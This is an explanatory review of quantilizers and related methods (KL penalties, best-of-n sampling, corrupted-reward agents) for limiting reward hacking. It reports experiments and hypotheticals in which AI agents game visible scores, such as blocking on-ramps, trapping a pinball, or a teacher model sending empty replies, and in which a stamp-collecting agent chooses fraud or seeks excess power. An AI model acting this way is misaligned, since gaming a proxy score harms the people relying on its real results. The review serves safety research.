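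Gillen's best guess at a remedy is to penalise plans that give the agent much more power than the collector would expect it to gain. A reader replied that some quantilizing agents can be stable, citing then-unpublished work by Alex Appel. A simpler precaution is to keep the settings out of the agent's reach, though that doesn't stop it from building something new.

### Is a quantilizer a maximiser limited to short plans?

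One critic considers quantilizers a failure because they are, for practical purposes, equivalent to maximisers that can only use short plans. A plan's length is the number of bits (zeros and ones) needed to specify it. The critic claims that a quantilizer with q = 2⁻ⁿ does about as well as a perfect maximiser whose plans are at most n bits long, give or take a constant number of bits. MIRI had already considered controlling an AI by restricting its output and wasn't satisfied with the idea, so the critic sees no reason to be happier with quantilizers.

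The argument works only if a random plan from the base distribution D has about a 1 in 2ⁿ chance of doing what any given n-bit plan does. The best n-bit plan then makes up at least that fraction of D, so a quantilizer with a slightly smaller q must do at least as well. In the other direction, a program can list random plans in a fixed order. About one in 2ⁿ of them is in the top 2⁻ⁿ of the ranking, so one should appear within a small multiple of 2ⁿ entries. The maximiser can specify that plan by its position in the list, which takes only slightly more than n bits.

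This argument is reasonable for random plans, but random plans are a poor starting point for a stamp collector. Random digits match the collector's card number once in 10¹⁶ attempts. To buy anything, the agent would need a q of about 10⁻¹⁶, or 53 bits, and Taylor's limit would then allow 10¹⁶ times the harm of random behaviour.

Contrary to the critic's assumption, releasing a virus is easy to describe but very rare among people, while an afternoon of haggling with dealers is common but can take pages to describe. A commenter suggests that a quantilizer with q = 0.25 and a human base is more like a human imitator combined with a superintelligence that can output only two bits, which serve as the random seed that determines what the imitated human does. The superintelligence can choose among a few things a person might do, but it can't write a plan of its own.

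By this count, q = 0.1 gives the optimiser about 3.3 bits of influence and q = 0.001 gives it about 10. *Quantilizers and Generative Models* criticises this as little influence for the sampling required, since an agent that works by sampling needs about 1,000 samples to get those 10 bits. Each extra bit also doubles the limit on harm. MIRI reports that Taylor proposed avoiding this trade-off through targeted impact, which requires the agent to have a low impact only in some restricted domain. *Quantilizers and Generative Models* reports no improvement that could be found, because the method seemed to produce exactly the same algorithm.

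## Experiments on simulated tasks

Carey compared an imitator, a quantilizer and a maximiser on three computer tasks. A simulation suits this comparison because the experimenter can show the agent one score as its stated utility and keep another to measure true value.

### Carey's three tasks

The tasks come from OpenAI Gym, a library of test environments. Carey changed only the score the agent sees.

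| Task | Visible score | True score | Human demonstrations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mountain Car | How far right the car is at each step | Minus one point per step | 901 |
| Hopper | Average forward lean at the ankle | One point per step, plus distance moved forward | 3,835 |
| Video Pinball | Points in the game | Points, minus a penalty for using a bumper trick | 380 |

In Mountain Car, a car starts in a valley and has to reach a finish line on the right-hand hill. The true score favours getting there quickly. The visible score favours being on the right, which is a plausible hint because the finish is there, but finishing ends the attempt, so the agent stops collecting points.

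Hopper is a simulated one-legged robot with three joints. Human players controlled it with six keys, and it tended to do better in attempts where it leaned further forward. In Video Pinball, a player can trap the ball between the upper-right bumpers and nudge the table to keep it bouncing there indefinitely. Carey assumed that the designer wants a high score without this trick.

The experimenter played all 901 games of Mountain Car. Carey and a student volunteer recorded the Hopper attempts in about four hours. The two players' counts add up to 3,735, so one of the figures is probably wrong. The pinball games came from an existing collection of recorded Atari games.

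To train a quantilizer, Carey sorted the recorded attempts by visible score, kept the top fraction q and trained a neural network on them to predict the player's move in each situation. The imitator learned the same way from all the attempts. The maximisers learned by trial and error (reinforcement learning) to raise the visible score.

These quantilizers rank attempts by their results, so luck can weaken the filter, as it did with the remembered card numbers. In Hopper, the agent also averaged the network's predictions instead of sampling from them. If half the players would push a joint forward and half would push it back, the average is no push, which none of them would have chosen. So the limit of 1/q on how much likelier an action can become doesn't strictly apply to this agent.

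### Results

In all three tasks, the maximisers got high visible scores and low true scores. The car stayed on the right-hand hill without going to the finish, the robot leaned forward and fell over, and the pinball agent trapped the ball. For Mountain Car, Carey chose a learning algorithm that performs well when given the true score, so the visible score seems to have caused the failure there.

The quantilizers had higher true scores than the maximisers in every task, but they did not consistently outscore the imitator. In Hopper, the quantilizer with q = 0.01 was substantially better than the imitator, while larger values of q brought little improvement. In Mountain Car and Video Pinball, the quantilizers did somewhat worse than the imitator. The claim in the paper's abstract that quantilization outperforms the baselines on these tasks is therefore too strong.

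The text gives a range of 0.125 to 0.5 for q, but the results figure shows values of 0.5, 0.25, 0.1 and 0.01. The only setting that clearly beat imitation was well outside the range in the text. Each result in the figure comes from five training runs.

The quantilizers did best in Hopper, although theory would have predicted Video Pinball. Video Pinball is the only one of the three tasks where a quantilizer has a guarantee, because the bumper trick can only lower the true score. In the other two, the hidden part of the score has no limit in either direction. But in Video Pinball, even the visible score showed no clear trend as q fell.

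This doesn't refute the guarantee, which is a lower bound on performance and can be below what an imitator gets. Carey also notes that the guarantee applies to an exact quantilizer, whereas these agents only approximated one from a sample of human play. At q = 0.1, the pinball quantilizer had only 38 games to learn from, while the imitator had 380. At q = 0.01, it had about four. For Mountain Car, the numbers are about 90 and nine. Some of the shortfall may come from having less data. An imitator trained on 38 games picked at random would be a fairer comparison.

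### The players' own mistakes

No task has an exact counterpart to the misremembered card number, but Hopper probably comes closest. Players recorded 3,835 attempts in about four hours, an average of less than four seconds each, so most attempts presumably ended in an early fall. An imitator of these players would also fall often.

A quantilizer needs a small q to exclude failures when people usually fail, and the Hopper results fit this. Keeping the top half or quarter of the attempts helped little, but keeping the best 38 or so helped a lot. Carey expected the improvement because these attempts also had better true scores. But the paper doesn't report how often the players or the trained agents fell, so the link to human mistakes is an inference.

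*When to use quantilization* assumes that teachers won't omit their own common mistakes from the score. Hopper seems to break this assumption, since its visible score has no penalty for falling. The ranking could remove falls only because the better attempts happened to lean further forward. If the players who fell fastest had leaned furthest forward, a small q would have selected for falling.

The tests are even less informative about rare and harmful plans like the stamp fraud. If one player in 10,000 would try some plan, there is about a 68% chance that it never appears in 3,835 attempts, and a 96% chance that it never appears in 380. A training sample of either size probably doesn't include the plan, so the experiment can't measure how much more likely quantilization would make it.

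### Everitt's corrupted rewards

Two years earlier, *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* had tested its threshold agent, which chooses among states instead of human actions. The paper also makes precise the condition that good states must far outnumber corrupt ones. For any level δ between 0 and 1, at most a fraction δ of the states may have a true reward below δ. At least half the states are then worth 0.5 or more, and at least a tenth are worth 0.9 or more. If the agent uses δ as its threshold, at least a fraction 1 − δ of the states will pass. Write f for the largest fraction of all states that could be corrupt. In the worst case, every corrupt state passes and is worth nothing, so the agent's average true reward is at least

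$$
\delta\left(1 - \frac{f}{1-\delta}\right)
$$

If a fraction f of the states are corrupt, the best threshold is δ = 1 − √f, which guarantees a reward of at least (1 − √f)². When 0.1% of the states are corrupt, the threshold is about 0.97 and the agent loses at most about 0.06 compared with a perfect reward of 1.

Some assumption of this kind is necessary. Everitt and colleagues prove that if any state's reward could be corrupt in any way, every agent's worst-case loss is at least half the largest possible loss. Even under the favourable condition, an agent that knows some rewards are corrupt and tries to infer the true ones can come close to the largest possible loss, because it settles on the state that looks best.

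The simulations used a grid of 25 tiles. One corrupt tile showed a reward of 1, but its true reward was 0. One, two or four goal tiles were worth 0.9, and the empty tiles were worth 0.1. Everitt and colleagues compared the quantilising agent with Q-learning, a standard reinforcement learning method, and with a softmax version that chooses actions at random but favours those with higher estimated value. They ran each agent 100 times, for a million steps each time. The table gives the average true reward. The last column shows the expected result for an agent that stays on a random tile among those that pass the threshold.

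| Goal tiles | Q-learning | Softmax | Quantilising, δ = 0.2 | δ = 0.5 | δ = 0.8 | Expected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.009 | 0.035 | 0.378 | 0.133 | 0.049 | 0.45 |
| 2 | 0.031 | 0.074 | 0.594 | 0.621 | 0.504 | 0.60 |
| 4 | 0.009 | 0.111 | 0.738 | 0.666 | 0.765 | 0.72 |

Q-learning spent almost all its time on the corrupt tile. With two or four goal tiles, the quantilising agent did far better and came fairly close to the expected figures. Despite its caution, it did about as well as Q-learning even on observed reward, the flawed measure.

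With a single goal tile, the true reward fell to 0.133 and 0.049 at the two higher thresholds, although all three thresholds let in the same two tiles and the agents should have done equally well. These gaps are too large to be chance over 100 runs, so the program probably departed in some way from the idealised agent. The shorter conference version of *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* gives results only for four goal tiles, where the agent did best.

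The averages also hide the risk in any single run. With four goal tiles, we would expect the quantilising agent to settle on the corrupt tile in one run out of five, after which it gets no true reward. Most of the grid's tiles are worth only 0.1, so the grid doesn't meet the theorem's condition and illustrates the idea without testing the guarantee.

The softmax results show that randomness alone isn't enough. Everitt and colleagues give an example that we can picture with 100 buttons. One button leads to an honest state worth slightly less than 1, and the other 99 lead to a corrupt state that looks slightly better but is worth nothing. An agent that chooses at random among the buttons nearly always ends up in the corrupt state. The quantilising agent chooses at random between the two states, so it has an even chance of picking the honest one. The odds for a quantilizer that starts from human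 behaviour would depend only on how often people press each button, not on how many buttons there are.

Most real tasks don't let an agent collect rewards by staying in one place. The paper has a more general version that chooses among whole policies, favouring those that draw their reward from many different states. Everitt and colleagues say it needs too much data and computation to be practical. In a boat-racing game, an agent learned to circle a lagoon hitting targets and lost every race. Circling scored only about 20% more than winning, so they speculate that a quantilising agent might give up about 20% of the visible score and could then choose among many winning routes.

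### Newer tests without a quantilizer

No newer experiment seems to compare all three of Carey's agents. The closest experiments replace the quantilizer with an agent penalized for departing from a base policy. *Correlated Proxies* reports tests on simulated traffic, pandemic control, insulin dosing and a gridworld where a robot waters tomatoes, as well as on a language model.

In the traffic task, the base policy follows a common model of human driving. The visible score is average speed, and the true score depends on commuting time. The maximiser learned to block the on-ramps, which let highway traffic move freely while cars on the ramps waited indefinitely. Human drivers hardly ever do this, so the penalty discourages it, and a quantilizer would rarely choose it for the same reason.

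| Task | Base policy | Maximiser | Agent with penalty | Agent trained on the true score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
| Pandemic | −12.26 | −29.57 | −11.17 | −2.65 |
| Insulin dosing (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
| Tomato gridworld | 5.86 | 2.35 | 9.17 | 8.54 |

The table shows median true scores over five training runs, and higher is better. The penalised agent beat both the base policy and the maximiser in every task, a better record against the base policy than Carey's quantilizers had against the imitator. But its scores are for the penalty strength that gave the best true score in each task. Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026) point out in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* that designers can't choose the strength this way in practice because they don't know the true score.

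In the pandemic and insulin tasks, the agent failed to improve on the base policy when the penalty compared only the choice of action at each step, and not how often the agent reached each situation. An agent could give slightly less insulin than the base policy each time and still leave the patient's glucose far outside the healthy range. This is some practical evidence that small departures compound over many choices.

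Liu and colleagues used the same five environments to train agents against the worst true score that fits what the designer knows. Their agents had better worst-case results than those trained with the earlier method. They found that the earlier method still reached situations that the base policy never visits, partly because the network estimating the difference between the two policies had too little training. More training greatly reduced these visits. A quantilizer with a learned model of people could make a similar error. Liu and colleagues left runs that reached such unseen situations out of their worst-case figures, so the figures are little guide to the most unfamiliar behaviour. *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026) uses safety gridworlds again, this time with language models.

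Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) predicts that quantilizers would perform significantly worse because they restrict all of an agent's planning, and says they are unlikely to be cost-effective. Carey's results partly support this, since the quantilizers usually failed to beat plain imitation. But much of the maximisers' lead in visible score was worthless, because they earned it by parking on a hill, falling over and trapping a ball.

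## Language models that pick the best of several samples

Some of Carey's quantilizers had only a few recorded attempts to learn from. A language model learns from an enormous amount of human writing, and a developer can draw as many samples from it as the budget allows.

### Human text as a base distribution

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next word, based on the text so far. In the first stage of training, it learns to predict text that people wrote. A program can then draw one word after another from these probabilities to produce a passage. If the text so far is a request for stamps, the passages will be plans for getting stamps, and their probabilities can serve as an approximate D.

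In *Quantilizers and Generative Models*, AI safety researcher Adam Jermyn suggests a prompt that describes a good person who wants to accomplish the task. The model then continues with that person's account of how they intend to do it. Jermyn notes that the model may instead write as someone who isn't so good but believes they are, since that person fits the prompt just as well.

Carey takes a more pessimistic view in a short online post. A model that continues a prompt is already a kind of quantilizer, because out of everything people might write, it keeps only the texts that begin with that prompt. Its q is the probability that a person would write the prompt, which is usually tiny, so the guarantee is very weak. But that guarantee compares the model with human writing in general. For the stamp collector, it makes more sense to compare the model with people who receive the same request,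 and a model that predicts those people accurately is just an imitator.

### The best of ten plans

In best-of-n sampling, a program draws n outputs from the model, scores each one and returns the one with the highest score. The score often comes from a reward model, a second network that predicts how people would rate an output. In the stamp example, the score can still be the expected number of stamps.

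A plan can win only if it turns up in at least one of the n draws, so its probability of winning is at most

$$
1 - (1 - D(a))^n \;\le\; n\,D(a)
$$

Best-of-n sampling makes no output more than n times as likely as it was in D. A quantilizer with q = 1/n has the same cap, so Taylor's limit on average harm also holds for best-of-n, with n in place of 1/q. The cap applies to any rule for choosing one of the n samples.

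With n = 10, the agent types the wrong card number only if all ten samples contain that error, which has probability 0.1¹⁰, or one in ten billion. The agent picks the harmful scheme whenever it appears among the ten, which has probability 1 − 0.999¹⁰, or about 1%. The last column of the table is for an agent described below.

| Plan | Person (D) | Quantilizer (q = 0.1) | Best of 10 | Agent with a KL penalty |
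|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful scheme | 0.1% | 1% | 1.0% | 12.8% |
| Bulk purchase | 19.9% | 99% | 88.3% | 18.0% |
| Ordinary purchase | 50% | 0% | 10.7% | 43.3% |
| Poor purchase | 20% | 0% | 0.0006% | 17.2% |
| Wrong card number | 10% | 0% | 0.00000001% | 8.6% |
| Average stamps | 351 | 1,990 | 1,889 | 13,017 |

The main difference between best-of-10 and the quantilizer is that best-of-10 still makes an ordinary purchase about a tenth of the time, when nothing better turns up. Its cutoff is gradual. Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Whether or Where?*, use a standard formula for this. If u is an output's position in the ranking, from 0 at the bottom to 1 at the top, best-of-n multiplies its probability by

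$$
n\,u^{\,n-1}
$$

For n = 10, the multiplier is 10 at the top, 3.9 at the 90th percentile and 1.3 at the 80th. A quantilizer's multiplier is 10 throughout the top tenth and zero below it. About 35% of best-of-10's choices come from outside the top tenth, so it gets slightly fewer stamps than the quantilizer under the same cap.

A developer who wants a true quantilizer can score a large batch of samples to estimate the 90th percentile, then draw new samples until one scores above it, which takes ten new draws on average. The developer can also draw 100 samples and pick one of the top ten at random. This still makes no action more than ten times as likely as it is in a single sample, and ordinary purchases fall to well under 0.1% of choices, but each decision takes ten times as many samples as best-of-10.

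Best-of-n can also do worse when n is too large. If the scheme does 150,000 stamps' worth of hidden harm, the average true value rises from 201 at n = 1 to 459 at n = 6, then falls to 396 at n = 10 and −21 at n = 20. Researchers have found the same rise and fall in real language models.

### Jermyn's argument about ability and safety

Jermyn argues that a quantilizer built this way becomes more dangerous as it becomes more capable. A single sample describes what a typical good person might do. It is very unlikely to be a plan for taking over the world, but also very unlikely to solve a hard problem in quantum chemistry, because such plans and such solutions are both rare in D.

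A developer can get more ability by asking for an extremely capable person in the prompt, which changes D itself. The model might then imitate a biologist whose very useful invention also makes engineered pandemics more likely. Jermyn points out that this problem isn't unique to AI, since it arises whenever people become more capable. Drawing many samples and keeping the best goes further, because the model may imitate a biologist more able than anyone alive. The more samples the developer searches, the less the outputs resemble those of the people the developer trusted.

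How much this matters depends on the task. At n = 2, the stamp collector's card errors already fall from 10% to 1%, while the scheme's probability only doubles to 0.2%. But if one sample in a million solves a research problem, the agent needs a million samples for a 63% chance of finding a solution. If a harmful output appears once in a billion samples and scores highly enough, the agent could then choose it once in a thousand runs.

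One commenter on the post replies that quantilizers are meant to be safer than systems that don't start from a generative model, rather than to make generative models safer, in cases where D is safe and the task needs little filtering. Buying stamps is such a case, and quantum chemistry may not be. Another reader warns that the guarantee disappears if the hidden cost of an action has no upper limit, and Jermyn doubts that useful limits exist. But Taylor's bound requires only that the average cost under D be finite.

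Readers also suggest ways to avoid generating n samples every time. A student model could learn from the outputs that pass the filter. Developers could also add a model's outputs to its training data while still asking for the best ones, so that the standard gradually rises. This has the same weakness as quantilizing many choices in a row. If each round learns only from the top 5% of the previous one, three rounds can make an output 8,000 times as likely as it was originally. Jermyn grants that slow improvement might avoid a sudden switch from imitating people to imitating an AI, but thinks a continuous path could plausibly lead from an average human to a very dangerous model.

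### Penalties on average divergence

Developers also train language models with a penalty for departing from a base model, like the penalised agents in *Correlated Proxies*. For language models, the usual measure is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

$$
\mathrm{KL}(P \,\|\, D) = \sum_a P(a)\,\ln\frac{P(a)}{D(a)}
$$

The divergence is the average logarithm of the multiplier, weighted by how often the agent chooses each action, and is measured in nats. If every action the agent ever takes is ten times as likely as in D, the divergence is ln 10, or about 2.3 nats.

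If each nat costs β points of score, the best possible agent chooses action a with probability

$$
P(a) = \frac{D(a)\,e^{U(a)/\beta}}{Z}
$$

where Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. The multiplier grows exponentially with the score, unlike a quantilizer's, which is the same for every plan above the cutoff.

The last column of the stamp table shows this agent with β = 20,000 stamps. Its divergence from people is 0.5 nats, compared with 1.6 for the quantilizer, so by this measure it behaves more like a person. Yet it runs the harmful scheme 128 times as often as people do. It also types the wrong card number 8.6% of the time, because the difference between zero stamps and 1,000 hardly matters when β is 20,000. No other agent with the same average divergence gets more stamps, but most of this agent's stamps come from fraud.

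The probability of a rarer plan can grow by an even larger factor. Within a divergence of 0.5 nats, an agent could follow a plan about 5% of the time even if only one person in a million would, a 50,000-fold increase. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026), which analyses training against automatic checkers, makes the general point that the penalty limits how much a model changes but not in which direction. The penalty guarantees a low rate of cheating only if the base model rarely cheats and the divergence is small.

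A pass-or-fail score can restore the cap on the multiplier. Suppose a plan passes if it yields at least 100 stamps and fails otherwise. All passing plans then get the same multiplier, which is at most 1/0.7 because 70% of people pass. *Wrong the Same Way* (2026) proves that with such a score, the share of cheating among accepted answers to a given prompt stays the same as in the base model. The proof treats each prompt separately, but real training adjusts one network on many prompts at once, which the paper finds can either suppress or amplify cheating.

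Replacing raw scores with percentiles also keeps the scheme's multiplier from becoming huge, because its 100,000 stamps would count for little more than the best bulk purchase. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues, 2025) shows that with percentiles, the best agent under a KL penalty behaves almost exactly like best-of-n with a random n. The two differ by less than 0.01 nats at the same average score.

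A different penalty can limit the multiplier without changing the score. *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (Huang, Block and colleagues, 2025) uses the chi-squared divergence as the penalty. The method drops outputs that score below a cutoff and multiplies the probability of each remaining output by an amount proportional to how far its score exceeds the cutoff. The largest multiplier is roughly the maximum score divided by β, while under a KL penalty it can be exponential in that ratio. The method is close to a quantilizer, except that its multiplier rises steadily above the cutoff instead of jumping to a fixed level.

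### A teacher who says nothing

Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024), in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, tested how a language model behaves when training limits its total KL divergence. Their agent played a teacher in a written conversation, and the base version of Mixtral, an open language model, played the student. The agent's reward was another model's rating of how positive the student's replies were. The agent could diverge from Mixtral by a total of 10 or 20 nats per conversation.

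The agents learned to give empty replies. When the student also replied with nothing, the rating was a neutral 0.5, and once both sides were sending empty replies, each further one used very little of the budget. GPT-3.5-turbo compared transcripts and judged the base model's teacher better than the 10-nat agent in 84.7% of comparisons and better than the 20-nat agent in 88.7%. The sample was small, with three training runs at 20 nats and four at 10. Cohen and colleagues discarded one of the 10-nat runs because the agent had learned too little.

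If spread evenly, a divergence of 10 nats would make behaviour about 22,000 times as likely from the agent as from Mixtral. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one real conversation in 22,000 has a teacher who keeps answering a student with silence. If they are right, the agent differed more from people than from Mixtral, because Mixtral overestimates how often people behave in simple, repetitive ways. A quantilizer that used Mixtral as its base would have the same error, though a best-of-10 agent would rarely find a silent teacher among its ten sampled conversations.

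Cohen and colleagues also prove that, after an unprecedented event, an agent can switch to nearly the highest-scoring behaviour while diverging only slightly from an idealised imitator, provided the event and the goal are simple to describe. More training data reduces this problem extremely slowly. They propose an imitator that asks for help when plausible models of the person make different predictions, but nobody knows how to build a practical version.

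*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) identifies another weakness of KL penalties. If very large errors in the score are common enough, a model can earn an arbitrarily high score while being no more useful than the base model. When errors are light-tailed, meaning very large ones are extremely rare, relaxing the penalty keeps improving true quality. Kwa and colleagues measured reward models that appeared to be light-tailed, but warn that future ones may not be.

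Some developers have since dropped the penalty. *DAPO* (2025), a method for training models to reason, leaves it out because such models move far from their starting point anyway. It also replaces the reward model with a rule that checks whether the final answer is correct.

### True quality as n grows

In the GPT-3 era, OpenAI used best-of-n to study how far a developer can optimise against a reward model before true quality drops. The KL divergence of best-of-n from the base model is ln n − (n − 1)/n, which is about 3.2 nats at n = 64. Best-of-64 sampling from WebGPT, a model that looked up answers on the web, outperformed a version trained by reinforcement learning. On tasks such as summarisation, reinforcement learning could typically move a model about 10 nats from the base model before true quality began to fall. Best-of-n would need an n of about 60,000 to diverge that far.

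Newer results vary much more. Huang and colleagues generated 20,000 answers to each question and resampled from them to estimate the effect of best-of-n. The table shows how much best-of-8,192 changed the accuracy of Phi-3-Mini, a small language model, as a percentage of its original accuracy. The reward models are in order of size, from 1.4 billion to 7 billion parameters.

| Test | OASST (1.4B) | Gemma-RM (2B) | Llama-RM (3B) | Armo-RM (7B) |
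|---|---|---|---|---|
| Primary-school mathematics (GSM8K) | −5.6% | +4.1% | +12.1% | +13.1% |
| Mathematics and chemistry (MMLU) | −5.6% | +7.6% | +25.4% | +16.2% |
| Advanced mathematics (MATH) | +3.3% | +15.4% | +41.7% | +21.7% |

With the smallest reward model, best-of-8,192 was worse than a single sample on two of the three tests, although the MMLU result was barely outside the margin of error. With the three larger reward models, it was better on every test. The cap allows an output to become up to 8,192 times as likely as it is in a single sample, but the losses were small.

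We can use Taylor's argument to see why a large n is risky. Let ε² be the reward model's average squared error on the base model's outputs. Squared errors can't be negative, so best-of-n increases their average by at most a factor of n, and the average error is at most √n × ε. If ε is 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1, this limit is 0.1 at n = 100 and 1, the entire scale, at n = 10,000. Huang and colleagues prove that losses can grow at about this rate in the worst case. They also prove a better guarantee for their chi-squared method, which doesn't weaken as n grows.

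In their experiments, the chi-squared method usually did somewhat better on average, but many of the differences were within the margin of error. *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (2026) defends best-of-n by judging it on win rate (how often its answer beats a competitor's) instead of average quality. The two measures are closely related when every answer is either right or wrong, as in these tests.

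In *From Curiosity to Caution*, Yu, Wu and Block (2026) found larger declines with a smaller n. They drew up to 512 answers from a Llama model with 3 billion parameters and scored them with the OASST reward model. They also trained a small network to recognise typical answers to GSM8K questions, so that the program could mark down unusual ones.

| Test | Reward model, best n | Reward model, n = 512 | Both scores, n = 512 | Typicality alone, n = 512 |
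|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 79.3% | 71.5% | 81.1% | 80.3% |
| MATH-500 | 11.5% | 8.5% | 10.1% | 11.9% |
| BigBench-Hard | 17.3% | 1.7% | 11.0% | 22.1% |

In one example, the answer that the reward model scored highest out of 1,000 answers to a question about laundry was a long step-by-step solution that reached the wrong result and didn't follow the required format. On BigBench-Hard, a set of difficult reasoning questions, the reward model's scores were so misleading that the program did best when it ignored them and chose the most typical answer. The case for imitation is similar, since it holds that using a bad score is worse than using no score.

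Khalaf and colleagues ran a more controlled test. They generated 60,000 responses to one summarisation prompt and gave the program a score that was correct except at the top, where higher scores meant lower quality. They compared best-of-n with a gentler rule that chooses among the n samples at random but favours high scores, so it has the same cap of n. When the error affected only the top 5% of responses, the gentler rule did about 10% better than best-of-n from roughly n = 50 onwards. In a second test, they trained small reward models to imitate a larger one that stood in for true quality. Some runs showed the familiar rise and fall in true quality. In others, the small model's score always conflicted with true quality, so it was best not to select at all.

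They also give a theorem that true quality either moves in one direction as n grows or changes direction exactly once, but this is too general as stated. Suppose that outputs are good between the 90th and 99th percentiles and again above the 99.99th, and bad everywhere else. The chance of a good output is 9% at n = 1, 70% at n = 30, 9.5% at n = 1,000 and almost 100% at n = 100,000, so it changes direction twice. Gui and colleagues avoid this problem by proving that, as n grows, true quality under best-of-n can't change direction more often than it does along the ranking.

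The top of the ranking matters most because best-of-64 already takes about half its choices from the top 1%. A reward model can therefore be accurate on average and still fail badly at large n. Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026), in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, describe this as a contest between the highest-scoring right answer and the highest-scoring wrong one. Suppose that both kinds of score follow bell curves, with right answers scoring higher on average but wrong answers more spread out. Selection helps at first, then hurts once the best wrong answer catches up, at roughly

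$$
n^\star = \exp\!\left(\frac{(\mu_c - \mu_w)^2}{2(\sigma_w - \sigma_c)^2}\right)
$$

Here μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the scores, with c for correct answers and w for wrong ones. If the means differ by 1 and the standard deviations by 0.5, the turning point is around n = 7. If the standard deviations differ by only 0.25, it is around n = 3,000. Small differences between reward models could therefore explain why some fail at n = 512 and others still help at n = 8,192. Bell curves have light tails, so light tails alone don't rule out a decline.

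Gui and colleagues found that such declines were rare. Across 70 combinations of task and scoring method, with 32 responses per prompt, the only declines were in code generation. In a separate test with up to 256 answers to each mathematics problem, accuracy did not clearly decline with any reward model that was given both the question and the answer. When one of these models was given only the answers to MATH-500 problems, accuracy peaked at n = 4 and then fell by six percentage points. Neither test rules out a decline at larger n.

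Nearly all these tests measure whether an answer is correct or how highly a larger model rates it. They are good evidence about mistakes that make the task fail, such as misremembering the card number, but much weaker evidence about a plan like the stamp fraud, which would pass a test that only counted stamps.

### Whether anyone uses quantilizers

No developer appears to have publicly described a current language model that uses quantilization with a trusted base distribution and a q chosen to limit harm. Huang and colleagues note that developers widely use best-of-n when training leading models, but developers generally choose n to improve quality within a computing budget. The samples also often come from a model already trained with reinforcement learning, so a cap of n limits harm only relative to that model, which may no longer behave much like a person.
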